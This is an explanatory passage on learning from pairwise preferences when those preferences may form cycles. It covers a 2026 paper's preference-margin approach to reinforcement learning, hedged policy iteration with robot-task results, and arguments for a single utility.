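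### Choices that form a cycle

A simple rule can produce a cycle. For example, a driver might compare routes on speed, scenery and road surface, and prefer whichever is better on at least two of the three.

| Route | Speed | Scenery | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q on speed and surface, Q beats R on speed and scenery, and R beats P on scenery and surface. No utilities can reproduce this cycle, because P's utility would have to be higher than Q's, Q's higher than R's, and R's higher than P's. If the driver chose the preferred route in each pair 75% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair would give all three routes the same utility, and the planner would treat the driver as indifferent despite these firm preferences.

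*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) replaces utilities with a preference margin M(z, z′), where z and z′ are each a state together with the action taken in it. The margin is positive if the user prefers z to z′, and it changes sign when the two are swapped. Any ordinary reward r gives a margin, r(z) − r(z′), but no reward gives cyclic margins.

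One policy's average margin over another is the mean margin between random moments from very long runs of each. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a positive average margin over it. If a policy can freely visit three moments, P, Q and R, where P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by a margin of 1, the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each, much like the von Neumann winner among bandit arms. If P's margin over Q rises to 2, the optimal shares become 1/4 for P, 1/4 for Q and 1/2 for R, because R beats P, which is now stronger.

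The main results assume that, under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the process eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. There is then an optimal policy that picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and no policy that uses the whole history does better. This randomness may be necessary when preferences form a cycle, though it never is with ordinary rewards.

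Finding this policy exactly also takes surprisingly little computation. Colaço Carr and colleagues optimize the share of time spent on each state and action. For the ten-junction network, this takes a linear program with 41 variables and 71 constraints, provided the network meets their condition. The more obvious approach, treating every deterministic policy as a move in a game, would involve 59,049 moves.

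Hedged policy iteration is an algorithm for larger problems. In each round, it calculates how often the current policy visits each state and action, then measures how much better or worse the future after each action would be than what the policy typically visits. It then raises the probability of the better actions. The policy may keep cycling from round to round, so the algorithm returns a policy whose visit frequencies match the average over all rounds. After K rounds, no policy can beat the returned policy by more than a margin proportional to 1/√K.

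The researchers tested two versions on 13 simulated robot tasks, two of which had cyclic margins. In one of the cyclic tasks, a walking robot's high posture beat speed, speed beat stability, and stability beat high posture. On the cyclic tasks, both versions learned more efficiently than SPPO, an earlier method that evaluates whole runs. On the 11 ordinary tasks, one version was significantly better than SPPO on seven and worse on one. The margins were programmed, but a further test with margins learned from 100,000 simulated comparisons per task gave similar results.

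It is less clear how a real user would supply the margins. The method compares single moments, which drivers can't easily judge out of context. The margin must also express how much better one moment is. If the planner uses the probability of winning minus one half as the margin, it may choose a policy that often wins by a small amount instead of a policy with a higher average reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest treating the choice probability as a logistic function of the margin and using that function to estimate the margin. This recovers reward differences when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

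### The case for a single utility

The classic argument against cycles is the money pump. A driver who holds a ticket for Q pays a euro to switch to P, another to switch to R, and a third to switch back to Q, ending up with the original ticket and three euros less. Incomparability is easier to defend. A driver who cannot choose between A and B might swap A for B and later B for a slightly worse version of A, but can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option already given up.

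A planner that doesn't assume weights must still recommend a policy, so someone eventually has to choose between the trade-offs. If the planner can mix policies at random, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of weights, so its recommendation could have come from a single utility.

The four-answer model contains a single utility. Among answers that express a clear preference, the odds of "first better" against "second better" are e^s, which is the Bradley–Terry model with the summed utilities. If the model is right, a planner that discards hesitations, as is common practice, still learns that sum correctly. It doesn't learn where the objectives conflict, which matters if the user wants to see several trade-offs but not if the goal is only to find the policy with the highest sum.

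Drago and colleagues model hesitation only as conflict between objectives, though they acknowledge that users may also hesitate because they lack information or find the question ambiguous. A driver who has never seen the coast road, for example, might have a definite utility for it after one trip. In the heart-transplant study, the success of linear weights supports a single utility for the choices people were willing to make. But when participants called a comparison "too close", the outcomes could have been either equally good or impossible to weigh against each other.
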